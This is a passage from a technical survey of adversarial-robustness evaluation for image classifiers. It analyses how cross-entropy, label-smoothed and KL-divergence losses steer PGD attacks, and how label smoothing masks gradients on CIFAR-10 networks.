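| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 56.85 | 53.67 | 53.66 | 53.42 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20.47 | 19.40 | 19.34 | 18.95 |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.69 | 93.63 | 93.62 | 92.71 |

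Excluding the Atzmon network, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than ordinary cross-entropy did. Most of that gain came from MIFPE. T-MIFPE never improved on MIFPE by more than 0.19 points and did slightly worse on two ImageNet networks. The results were good except on the MMA network, whose robustness both losses still overestimate by more than seven points.

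Floating-point error probably does not explain the gains on ordinary robust networks. Schwinn and colleagues found that two of their 19 networks had an average confidence of about 0.95 and two had exceptionally low confidence. The other fifteen averaged 0.67. At that confidence, rounding changes the total weight $1-p_y$ by less than one part in a million. Some images have much higher confidence than the average, so rounding may still matter for a few of them. Rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class relative to the others, and this would happen even in exact arithmetic.

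### Effort spread over many wrong classes

The pulls towards different wrong classes can cancel, as in the three-class example, or even make PGD change a pixel in the wrong direction. The hesitant prediction in the earlier ten-class example has 0.60 on the correct class, 0.25 on the main rival and 0.15 shared among eight minor classes. If brightening a pixel raises the main rival's logit at a rate of 1, lowers each minor class's logit at a rate of 2 and leaves the correct class's logit unchanged, the cross-entropy gradient for that pixel is $0.25\times1-0.15\times2=-0.05$. PGD therefore darkens the pixel, although brightening it would raise the logit of the main rival, the only wrong class close to overtaking the correct one.

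The scale of the logits controls how much this matters. Multiplying them by a large constant concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring wrong class but risks saturation, while dividing them by one prevents saturation but evens out the weights, until each of nine wrong classes gets 11%. Dividing by 1,000 can therefore fix an attack that fails on a saturated network, but it can also weaken an attack on an ordinary network.

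MIFPE changes how the weight is divided among the rival classes as the attack proceeds. For the hesitant prediction, it raises the main rival's share from 63% to 71%. For the confident prediction in the same example (0.97 on the correct class and 0.02 on the main rival), it lowers the share from 67% to 20%. As the correct class's lead shrinks towards zero, the main rival's share approaches 100%, provided the other classes stay behind. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight widely at first and acts much like the margin loss near the decision boundary. This could well account for gains of two or three points even if rounding error played no part. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the explanations, because it removes most of the rounding error without changing the weights.

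Schwinn and colleagues report evidence that the scale of the logits matters even without saturation. Two of the networks they tested never gave any class a probability above 0.51, because their logits were all close to zero. On one of these, by Jin and Rinard, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 52.34%. Dividing the logits by their largest absolute value and multiplying by a tuned constant lowered it to 18.29%. They attribute the original failure to a loss that changes too little between steps. This may play a part, because the attack they used, Auto-PGD, compares loss values when it adjusts its step size. But the direction of each step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, and nearly equal weights on all the wrong classes seem at least as likely a cause.

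Rescaling missed some errors on that network. Schwinn and colleagues next replaced cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the prediction and the label, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 18.13%. When they added random noise to the network's output at each step to make the attack explore different directions, accuracy fell to 7.54%.

They added the noise because they had found that attacks make models mistake images for only a few wrong classes, mostly within pairs such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. Cross-entropy gives every wrong class some weight, but PGD follows a single combined direction at each step rather than trying each class, and it tends to end at one of these similar classes. This also happens with other losses, since the attack that produced those errors used a margin-based loss.

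### Final loss as a measure of robustness

Within one network, a higher cross-entropy usually means a stronger attack. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on four adversarially trained networks. Auto-PGD reached the highest average loss on all of them and nearly always left the lowest accuracy. Comparing the loss between networks is much less reliable, because dividing a network's logits by ten changes its loss without changing its robustness.

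Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examines such a comparison by recording the loss at every step of PGD. The experiments use Fashion-MNIST (28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and a small network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version on clean pictures and two with adversarial training, at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack was 20-step PGD with cross-entropy and a step size of a quarter of the budget. Durgule measured robust accuracy on the full test set with three random starts, and recorded trajectories from one random start on each of 3,000 pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack.

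The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar mean losses, 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 kept 8.35% accuracy, while the one trained at 0.2 kept 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the mean loss doesn't reliably distinguish robust networks from less robust ones.

That comparison pairs the reported losses from attacks at a budget of 0.1 with the 60-point accuracy gap at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks had 72.98% and 75.26% robust accuracy, so similar losses went with similar accuracies. Durgule also recorded trajectories at 0.2 but doesn't report their mean losses, which are needed to support the argument.

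The conclusion is still right in principle, because average loss is a poor measure of how many pictures the network misclassifies. If every picture has a loss of 0.40, the network classifies all of them correctly, since any loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct answer. If 85% of the pictures have a loss of 0.05 and the other 15% have a loss of 2.4, the mean is again 0.40, but with ten classes the network must misclassify all of that 15%.

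Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the start of the attack, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy only with cross-entropy PGD. Without results from an attack that uses another loss or no gradients, we can't tell whether PGD searched well where the gradient was steady and missed errors where it was erratic.

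## PGD with a label-smoothed loss

A saturated network gives the correct class probability 1, which matches the label, so the gradient PGD uses is zero. Smoothing the label with $a=0.1$ and ten classes lowers the target for the correct class to 0.91. The prediction no longer matches the target, so the gradient is nonzero, but on confidently classified images it mostly points away from misclassification.

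In this section, only the attack loss uses smoothed labels. This changes which adversarial examples the search finds, but not the network or its true robust accuracy. Most work on label smoothing and robustness instead smooths labels during training, which changes the network. Gowal and colleagues used smoothed labels in the loss that updates the weights, but kept one-hot labels in the attack that generated the training images. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) trains networks with smoothing of up to 0.4, then attacks them with ordinary cross-entropy and a margin loss. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label smoothing as an adversarial perturbation of the label, separate from the perturbation of the image.

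Sources also define the strength of smoothing differently. In *What is the formula for cross entropy loss with label smoothing?*, a PyTorch forum user found that a home-made loss disagreed with the built-in one. The home-made loss gave the correct class a target of $1-a$ and each wrong class $a/(K-1)$. With $a=0.1$ and $K=10$, these targets are 0.90 and 0.011, compared with 0.91 and 0.01 in the built-in loss. That difference hardly matters, but *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses "smoothing factor" to mean the share that stays on the correct label. A factor of 0.9 is therefore mild in that paper, whereas $a=0.9$ in the formula used here leaves the correct class a target of only 0.19.

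### Where the direction reverses

Fu and colleagues rewrite the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a second term:

$$H_a=-\log p_y+\frac{a}{K}\sum_{i\neq y}(z_y-z_i)$$

The second term sums the correct class's margins over all the other classes. An attack can therefore raise this loss in two opposite ways, by making the correct class less probable or by increasing its margins.

PGD's direction depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For a wrong class $i$, this derivative is $p_i-a/K$, so the attack pushes the image away from any wrong class whose probability is below $a/K$. For the correct class, it is $p_y-(1-a+a/K)$, so raising the correct logit increases the loss whenever $p_y$ exceeds $1-a+a/K$. For $a=0.1$ and ten classes, the two thresholds are 0.01 and 0.91.

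*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) derives the same 0.91 threshold for training, where the reversal is useful. Training lowers the loss, so once the network's confidence on a picture passes 0.91, the update reduces the correct logit and keeps the network from becoming overconfident. PGD raises the loss, so its update has the opposite effect and increases the correct logit above 0.91.

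The smoothed loss is a convex function of the logits, with its minimum where the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed label. PGD increases the loss, so it moves the prediction further from the smoothed label on whichever side it starts. If the smoothed label gives the correct class a probability between 0.80 and 0.99, PGD lowers a starting probability of 0.80 further but raises one of 0.99 towards 1.

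On a fully saturated network, the derivative of the loss is $-0.01$ for every wrong logit and $+0.09$ for the correct one. These values are large enough for 32-bit arithmetic, so smoothing fixes the underflow and most of the rounding error. It also hides the attack's failure, because a check for zero gradients will find none and the loss will rise at every step while the network becomes more confident in the correct class.

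Smoothing also removes the guarantee that, with ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means an error. The smoothed loss of a correctly classified picture is limited only by the network's logits. For example, if the correct class's logit exceeds each of the other nine by 30, the loss is $0.01\times9\times30=2.7$. Even a search that finds the exact maximum might therefore return a picture that the network classifies correctly.

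### The confident and the hesitant prediction

Of the two ten-class predictions used earlier, the confident one (0.97 on the correct class, 0.02 on the next most likely class) lies above the threshold, and the hesitant one (0.60 and 0.25) lies below it.

| Prediction | Weight on the main rival | Weight on each other rival | Total weight | Derivative for the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | +0.01 | −0.00875 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
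| Hesitant | +0.24 | +0.00875 | +0.31 | −0.31 |

On the confident prediction, the smoothed loss still increases with the main rival's logit, but it increases six times as fast with the correct logit. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the main rival's logit at a rate of 1, lowers the correct logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which would be ideal for an attacker. The cross-entropy gradient for this pixel is $0.02+0.03=+0.05$, so ordinary PGD brightens it. The smoothed gradient is $0.01-0.06=-0.05$, so PGD with the smoothed loss darkens it by a full step.

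Smoothing helps on the hesitant prediction. Subtracting 0.01 from every weight barely reduces the main rival's weight but halves those of the minor classes, so the main rival's share of the total rises from 63% to 77%. Cross-entropy gave the wrong direction for the earlier pixel because brightening it raised the main rival's logit at a rate of 1 and lowered each minor class's logit at a rate of 2. With smoothing, the gradient at that pixel is $0.24-0.07\times2=+0.10$, which has the correct sign.

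Less smoothing moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. For the confident prediction, the correct logit has a negative derivative only if $a$ is below about 0.033, and the eight minor classes all have positive weights only if $a$ is below 0.0125. These limits are even lower for images that the model classifies more confidently.

### The linear model

In the two-class linear model, the margin is $4-6d$ and the classifier errs once $d$ exceeds 2/3. The smoothed target with $a=0.1$ is 0.95 and 0.05, and the slope of the loss is

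$$\frac{\partial H_a}{\partial d}=6\,(p_{\text{wrong}}-0.05)$$

At the clean image, the wrong class has a probability of 0.018, so the slope of the loss is $-0.19$. PGD therefore moves away from the boundary, ends at $d=-1$ and leaves the correct class with a margin of 10 logits.

The slope changes sign at $d=0.176$, where the correct class has probability 0.95. PGD reaches the error if it starts above that value and otherwise ends at $d=-1$. A start drawn uniformly from $-1$ to 1 therefore succeeds 41% of the time, and at least one of five such starts succeeds 93% of the time.

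The smoothed loss is a suitable objective here, but PGD has difficulty reaching its maximum. The loss is 2.03 at $d=1$, where the classifier errs, and only 0.50 at $d=-1$, so an exact search would choose $d=1$. To get there from the clean image, PGD would first have to cross a minimum of the loss.

| Smoothing $a$ | Correct-class probability at which the direction reverses | From the clean picture | One random start | Five random starts |
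|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | succeeds | 61% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | fails | 41% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | fails | 26% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | fails | 18% | 64% |

Random restarts succeed in this table largely because each one draws only one number. Suppose the same linear model had 3,072 pixel values of equal influence. A random start would then help at about half the pixels and hurt at the rest. These effects would nearly cancel, so $d$ would typically land within about 0.01 of zero, and almost no start would get past 0.176. The outcome would therefore depend on the model's confidence on the clean image. With $a=0.1$ every restart would fail, as the clean start does, and with $a=0.01$ every restart would succeed.

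### Expected results on standard and adversarially trained networks

The following predictions come from the weights, not from an experiment.

On a standard network, PGD with $a=0.1$ should miss a large share of the adversarial examples that ordinary PGD finds. Every wrong class has a negative weight once the correct class leads each of them by 4.6 logits, since $e^{-4.6}$ is about 0.01. Leads of that size should be common in Fu and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network, whose logits spread over about 20. The smoothed attack could therefore leave such a network with much of its clean accuracy. It is hard to say how much, because deep networks are far from linear, and a random start or a large first step may reach a point where the network is less confident and the attack would move toward misclassification.

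Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident, with average confidence of about 0.67 on most of those that Schwinn and colleagues tested. For a typical picture on such a network, the smoothed attack should behave like ordinary PGD, with slightly more weight on the most likely wrong class. Many pictures could still have confidence above 0.91, and on those the attack starts in the wrong direction. Many of them are probably robust anyway, so this would make little difference to the attack's success rate. The measured accuracy should be close to the cross-entropy figure, and could be higher or lower.

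If both predictions hold, the smoothed attack could rank networks wrongly. A standard network with no real robustness might appear more robust than an adversarially trained one, only because it is more confident.

### The nearest measurements

No published measurement of PGD with a smoothed label in the attack loss has turned up, in papers or in the documentation of attack libraries. The closest evidence concerns a loss that pushes in the opposite direction. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, propose relative cross-entropy (RCE), which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all possible labels:

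$$\mathrm{RCE}=-\log p_y+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The smoothed loss adds a share of that same average, and a line of algebra gives

$$H_a=-\log p_y-a\cdot\mathrm{RCE}$$

Smoothing the attack label therefore subtracts a small amount of RCE from the cross-entropy. On a saturated network, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, and the remaining gradient points exactly opposite to the RCE gradient.

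RCE gives every wrong class the weight $1/K$, whatever the prediction, so its weights neither vanish nor change sign. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a standard ResNet-50, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of size 4/255, starting from the clean image. Cross-entropy, a margin loss and RCE all fooled the network on every image. The correct class fell to an average rank of 391 out of 1,000 under the margin loss, 753 under cross-entropy and 1,000 under RCE. Dividing the logits by 8 before computing the cross-entropy moved the average rank to 999.6, because evening out the probabilities makes cross-entropy behave like RCE.

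RCE is very good at driving down the correct class, which suggests that subtracting it is a bad idea on confident networks. But an attack that already succeeds on every picture can't show any effect on robust accuracy, and a lower rank for the correct class doesn't always come with more errors. The same paper also reports tests in which perturbations computed on one CIFAR-10 network, using a version of the attack with momentum, were applied to other networks. On a VGG-19 network, RCE pushed the correct class down to an average rank of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for cross-entropy, but it caused errors on 96.1% of pictures, compared with 98.4% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RCE caused more errors than cross-entropy on all four networks tested. The CIFAR-10 result fits the hesitant example, where spreading the push evenly over the rival classes is wasteful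 and a little positive smoothing concentrates it.

Struppek and colleagues also study training with a negative smoothing factor. In an attack loss, a negative $a$ would add RCE to the cross-entropy. Every wrong class would have a positive weight, $p_i+|a|/K$, so the attack would avoid saturation without reversing direction. In the linear model, it would reach the error from every starting point. However, it would also put more weight on minor classes. With $a=-0.1$, the main rival's share on the hesitant prediction would fall from 63% to 53%.

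Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, made training examples by using a soft target to perturb images, moving the prediction towards a uniform distribution. This lowers the average cross-entropy over all labels, whereas label-smoothed PGD raises it.

Attack libraries rarely offer label smoothing as an option. The PGD attack in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, always uses plain cross-entropy, and the library's Auto-PGD allows only cross-entropy or a rescaled margin loss. AdverTorch, a toolbox from RBC Borealis, accepts a loss function from the user. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gets the loss gradient from the wrapped model, so a smoothed training loss could probably carry over into the attack unnoticed. This would be a particular problem for a network trained with the same smoothing, because its clean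 predictions tend to lie near the smoothed label. The loss is near its minimum there, so the gradient is close to zero and small errors of fit determine the direction of the first step.

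## PGD with a KL-divergence loss

The KL attack starts exactly at the minimum of its loss on every picture, because its target is the network's own clean prediction. Torchattacks offers this attack from TRADES on its own, under the name TPGD. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, defines it as

$$x'_0=x+0.001\cdot\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\Delta\Big(x'_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'_t}\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'_t))\big)\Big)$$

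The first part adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one brightness level (1/255). The second part is ordinary PGD with a different loss. Kim's example uses a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255, so the first step is about eight times the standard deviation of the noise.

The order of the two predictions in the divergence can vary even within one paper. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts the perturbed prediction first in its attack formula but the clean prediction first in its definition of the loss. PyTorch's KL function takes the perturbed prediction as its first argument but computes KL(clean ‖ perturbed), which may explain the mixed notation.

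### Why the attack needs noise

At the clean image, every KL weight $p_i(x')-p_i(x)$ is zero, so the gradient is zero and a sign step leaves the image unchanged. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) omit the random start from their formula for the attack in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. Taken literally, the formula returns the clean image after any number of steps, so it is presumably shorthand.

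Close to the clean picture, the loss is a quadratic form in the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla_x\log p_k(x)\,\nabla_x\log p_k(x)^\top$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, taken here with respect to the pixels and not the network's weights. A more concrete way to read it is through the logits. If $u_k=\delta\cdot\nabla_x z_k$ is the change that $\delta$ makes to logit $k$, then

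$$\delta^\top F\,\delta=\sum_k p_k(x)\,(u_k-\bar u)^2,\qquad \bar u=\sum_k p_k(x)\,u_k$$

To second order, the loss is therefore half the variance of the logit changes $u_k$, weighted by the clean class probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the loss. Reversing the perturbation flips the sign of every $u_k$ but leaves the squares unchanged, so $\delta$ and $-\delta$ have the same loss to second order, even though one may cause an error and the other a more confident correct answer.

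The gradient near the clean image is $F\delta$. Since $\delta^\top F\delta$ is never negative, following the gradient increases whatever change the noise already made. If the noise raised the probability of the correct class, the attack starts by raising it further.

### The linear model again

In the two-class linear model, the margin is $4-6d$, so the classifier errs once $d$ exceeds 2/3. The wrong class has probability 0.018 on the clean image, so the slope of the KL loss with respect to $d$ is $6\,(p_{\text{wrong}}-0.018)$.

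| Position $d$ | Margin | KL divergence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.0026 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.0039 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −2 | 2.00 | 5.18 |

The loss is far higher at $d=1$, where the classifier makes an error, than at $d=-1$, so an exact search would find the error. PGD finds it only when it starts at a positive $d$. A start drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is positive half the time, so at least one of five starts succeeds with probability $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%.

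These odds decline less in high dimensions than the odds for the smoothed loss, because the KL attack changes direction exactly at $d=0$. With 3,072 pixels of equal influence, TPGD's noise typically moves $d$ by less than a thousandth, but half of its starts still land on the useful side, so restarts still help. Running the second attack from the mirror image of the first start takes even less computation in this model, since one of the two must succeed.

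With ten classes, the attack's direction depends less on luck in the random start than it does with two. The noise raises some wrong logits relative to the correct one, and the attack pushes towards those classes. If all ten logits changed independently and by similar amounts, the correct class would gain on every other class in only one start in ten. But the attack's early steps may still push towards a class it can't reach and away from the main competing class.

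On very confident networks, the KL attack saturates for the same reason as cross-entropy. Its first gradient is also more sensitive to rounding error, because it consists of differences between nearly equal probabilities.

### Virtual adversarial training

Takeru Miyato and colleagues used the same quadratic form in virtual adversarial training, which is "virtual" because the network's prediction replaces the label. The method searches for the perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ length that changes the prediction most. To second order, this perturbation is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to that length.

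For a CIFAR-10 picture, $F$ has 3,072 rows and columns, so building it would be expensive. Power iteration finds the eigenvector without doing so:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the KL loss at $x+\xi v$, where $\xi$ is a very small number. The gradient at $x$ is zero, so this is approximately $\xi Fv$.
3. Divide the result by its length and use it as the new $v$.
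4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed, then take $\delta=\epsilon v$.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and $v$ starts with equal parts of both eigenvectors, their ratio is 4 to 1 after one round and 16 to 1 after two. Miyato and colleagues found that a single round was usually enough for training. In the two-class linear model, one round is exact because $F$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

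The first step of TPGD is nearly the same calculation as in virtual adversarial training. Both apply $F$ to random noise, but TPGD then takes the sign of each component instead of scaling the result to a unit vector. Virtual adversarial training finds its direction near the clean image and takes a single step to the edge of the budget, whereas TPGD recomputes the gradient as it moves outwards, where the quadratic approximation may no longer hold.

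Power iteration doesn't determine the sign of $v$, because $v$ and $-v$ are both eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. The sign matters little for making predictions stable, since a large change in either direction is worth penalising, but it matters more for finding an error.

### Weights partway through an attack

Once the prediction has moved, the KL attack favours the wrong classes whose probability has risen the most, which may not be the wrong classes with the highest probability. The hesitant prediction starts with 0.60 on the correct class, 0.25 on the main rival and 0.01875 on each of eight minor classes. After a few steps, it might have 0.45 on the correct class, 0.30 on the main rival and 0.03125 on each minor class.

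| Attack loss | Weight on the main rival | Weight on the eight others together | Main rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| KL, clean prediction first | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| KL, perturbed prediction first | 0.04 | 0.11 | 25% |

The main rival is the class closest to becoming the prediction, but the minor classes have together gained twice as much probability, so the KL attack gives them twice the weight. This can reverse the direction of a step. If brightening a pixel raises the main rival's logit at a rate of 1 and lowers each minor logit at the same rate, the cross-entropy gradient is $0.30-0.25=+0.05$ and the KL gradient is $0.05-0.10=-0.05$. The KL attack therefore darkens the pixel when it should brighten it.

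The KL loss doesn't always spread its weight across the wrong classes more widely than cross-entropy does. If the prediction had instead moved to 0.30 for the true class, 0.50 for the main rival and 0.025 for each of the other eight classes, the main rival would get 83% of the KL weight, compared with 71% for cross-entropy. A class that gains probability early gets more weight in later steps, so the outcome depends heavily on which class the noise and the first few steps happened to favour.

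When the clean prediction is confident, the two losses soon give the wrong classes similar weights. The KL weights are the cross-entropy weights minus the clean wrong-class probabilities, which add up to $1-p_y(x)$, or 0.03 for the confident prediction with 0.97 on the correct class. If an attack moves this prediction to the hesitant one, cross-entropy gives the main rival a weight of 0.25 and the other wrong classes 0.15 together, while KL gives them 0.23 and 0.14. The main rival's share is about 62% either way. On a standard network, the choice of loss should therefore matter mostly in the first step or two, before the prediction has moved.

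### Large changes that are not errors

Gao and colleagues describe the KL attack as maximizing the change in the predicted distribution rather than finding the most adversarial image. How much these goals differ depends on how confident the network was before the attack.

An error does require a certain amount of change. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, use Pinsker's inequality to relate the KL divergence to ordinary distance:

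$$\tfrac12\,\|P-Q\|_1^2\le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Here $\|P-Q\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in class probability. For another class to become as probable as the correct one, this sum must be at least as large as the correct class's lead on the clean input, so the divergence must be at least half the square of that lead. For the hesitant prediction, this lower bound is 0.06. The exact minimum is 0.07, reached when the top two classes split their combined probability equally and the other probabilities don't change. For the confident prediction, the exact minimum is 0.59.

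The reverse doesn't hold, because a large divergence can occur without an error. Suppose a perturbation changes the correct class's logit by three relative to every other logit.

| Clean prediction | KL if the correct logit falls by 3 | KL if it rises by 3 | Smallest KL at an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Confident | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

On the hesitant prediction, the loss is almost as high when the network becomes more certain of the correct answer as when it gets the answer wrong. A rise of three logits gives a divergence about ten times the smallest divergence possible with a misclassification. If the attack could produce a rise of three logits but a fall of only one, even an exact search would select the rise. This is less of a problem for the confident prediction, which changes very little when the network becomes still more confident. Adversarially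 trained networks are usually closer to the hesitant case.

Pang and colleagues note that the KL divergence is asymmetric and so not a true distance. The loss therefore depends on which prediction comes first. With the clean prediction first, the loss grows without limit as a class that had some probability loses nearly all of it, so near-certainty in the correct answer can produce a very high loss. With the perturbed prediction first, the loss has a ceiling that depends on which class the network becomes certain of. For the hesitant prediction, the ceiling is 0.51 for the correct class, 1.39 for the main rival and 3.98 for any one minor class. This version rewards growing confidence in the correct answer less, but gives a large reward for reaching the least likely class, which is usually the hardest to reach. Near the clean picture, both versions have the same quadratic form, so both have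 the problem with the starting side.

### Pictures the network already gets wrong

Unlike cross-entropy, the KL attack doesn't use the correct label. It moves the prediction away from the clean image's prediction, which can correct a misclassification. Suppose the linear model starts with a margin of −1, so the clean image is already misclassified. Half of the random starts would end at $d=-1$, where the margin is 5 and the classifier is right.

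Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Bridged adversarial training*, note that attacks generally don't turn a misclassified picture into a correctly classified one. That is a fair assumption for attacks that use the label, but not for the KL attack. A KL evaluation therefore has to count every picture that was misclassified before the attack as an error, whatever the attack does to it. Measuring only accuracy on the attacked pictures would overstate robustness. One of Kim and colleagues' TRADES networks misclassified 17.8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so this mistake could add at most 17.8 percentage points to its measured robustness.

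### What the loss is good for

The features that make KL divergence a doubtful test of robustness are useful in training, where TRADES uses it to penalize inconsistent predictions. Because the penalty needs no label, virtual adversarial training can also apply it to unlabelled pictures and use ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled ones. The KL attack needs no labels either, so it can check how stable a deployed network's predictions are on new, unlabelled pictures, but not how many of those predictions are correct.

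A network's predictions can change less under attack, as measured by KL divergence, without its robust accuracy being higher. Kim and colleagues used 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 to compare a network from ordinary adversarial training with one from TRADES. The networks' robust accuracies were close, at 53.94% and 52.98% respectively, but the TRADES network's predictions changed less. It also had smaller margins, meaning that the correct class had a smaller lead in probability.

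Pang and colleagues raise a related objection to the losses used in robust training. Robustness requires only the top label to stay the same within the perturbation budget, but these losses penalize any change in the predicted distribution. Pang and colleagues call this "an overcorrection towards smoothness". The objection applies directly to a KL evaluation, which searches for changes in the distribution even when the top label stays the same.

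The KL divergence can also be a warning sign during training, though not an especially early one. Teymourian and colleagues tracked several measures as a network trained on one-step attacks approached catastrophic overfitting. Two measures based on gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under one-step attacks and accuracy under multi-step attacks. The KL divergence from TRADES changed later than both measures.

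### KL against cross-entropy as a test

Published comparisons of the two losses as evaluation attacks on the same network are hard to find. The large comparison by Croce and Hein covers cross-entropy and two margin-based losses, but not KL. The weights suggest that KL should be the weaker test on adversarially trained networks, since it depends on which side of the clean input the attack starts, gives extra weight to minor classes and can reward making the network more confident. The gap might be widest on TRADES networks, which are trained against this attack. On standard networks, a few restarts should bring KL close to cross-entropy. The size of these differences in percentage points can't be predicted from this reasoning.

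Comparing KL and cross-entropy PGD in Torchattacks requires setting the parameters by hand, because the examples in Kim's report use different schedules. The example for TPGD, the KL attack, takes seven steps of 2/255 from a noisy start, while the one for cross-entropy PGD takes two steps of 4/255 from the clean image. Step size alone can change the result. Croce and Hein ran cross-entropy PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and accuracy was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with a step size of $2\epsilon$ than with $\epsilon/4$. A difference of that size between KL and cross-entropy would be weak evidence that the loss matters unless both attacks used the same schedule.

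The closest published numbers come from using these losses in training. Kim and colleagues trained two pairs of networks with their own method, using cross-entropy to generate the training images for one network in each pair and KL for the other. Under AutoAttack, the cross-entropy network scored higher in one pair (52.41% to 51.37%) and the KL network scored higher in the other (51.89% to 51.56%). Each figure comes from a single run, and a loss that generates good training images need not be the one that finds the most errors in a trained network.

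## Models trained with smoothed labels or with a different attack

An attack that works well on one network can fail on another that is no more robust, because training shapes the gradients that PGD follows. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients fail to lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist. Saturation, as in the network by Atzmon and colleagues, is one form. Networks trained with smoothed labels can mask their gradients in another way. Near the clean image, their gradients are a poor guide to where the errors are, even though rounding doesn't spoil them.

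In what follows, the smoothed labels are in the training loss, and the attacker uses the ordinary one-hot label unless stated otherwise.

### How smoothed labels limit the margins

With one-hot labels, the training loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead over each wrong class grows, so no finite lead is best. Fu and colleagues show how smoothing changes this. The weight on wrong class $i$ is now $p_i-a/K$, so training widens the lead over that class while $p_i$ is above $a/K$ and narrows it when $p_i$ is below. The two tendencies balance when every wrong class has probability $a/K$. All the leads are then equal, and solving for their common value $M^*$ gives

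$$M^*=\log\frac{1-a+a/K}{a/K}$$

Fu and colleagues also measured the range of the logits in CIFAR-10 networks trained with different amounts of smoothing. The width of each range is close to the lead the formula predicts.

| Smoothing $a$ | Lead from the formula | Measured range of logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

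Since rescaling the logits changes every lead but no prediction, what matters is the size of the lead relative to how fast the attacker can reduce it. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write this as a ratio. If the network were linear around the picture, a sign step of size $\epsilon$ could reduce the lead over class $i$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Class $i$ would therefore overtake the correct class at a budget of

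$$\epsilon_i=\frac{z_y-z_i}{\|\nabla_x(z_y-z_i)\|_1}$$

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both the leads and the gradients in this ratio, but the gradients much more. They hoped that smoothed labels, which reduce the leads directly, would reduce the gradients in the same way with far less computation.

### A network with 75% accuracy under PGD and almost no robustness

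Fu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, a large image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with $a=0.9$, which made the target 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong class. They chose $a=0.9$ because accuracy under 20-step PGD rose markedly once $a$ passed 0.3 and peaked at 0.9. If PGD is failing because of masking, this procedure selects the network on which PGD fails most. The network classified 94.74% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.44% for the same architecture trained without smoothing.

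They compared it with two adversarially trained networks, one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other with TRADES, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

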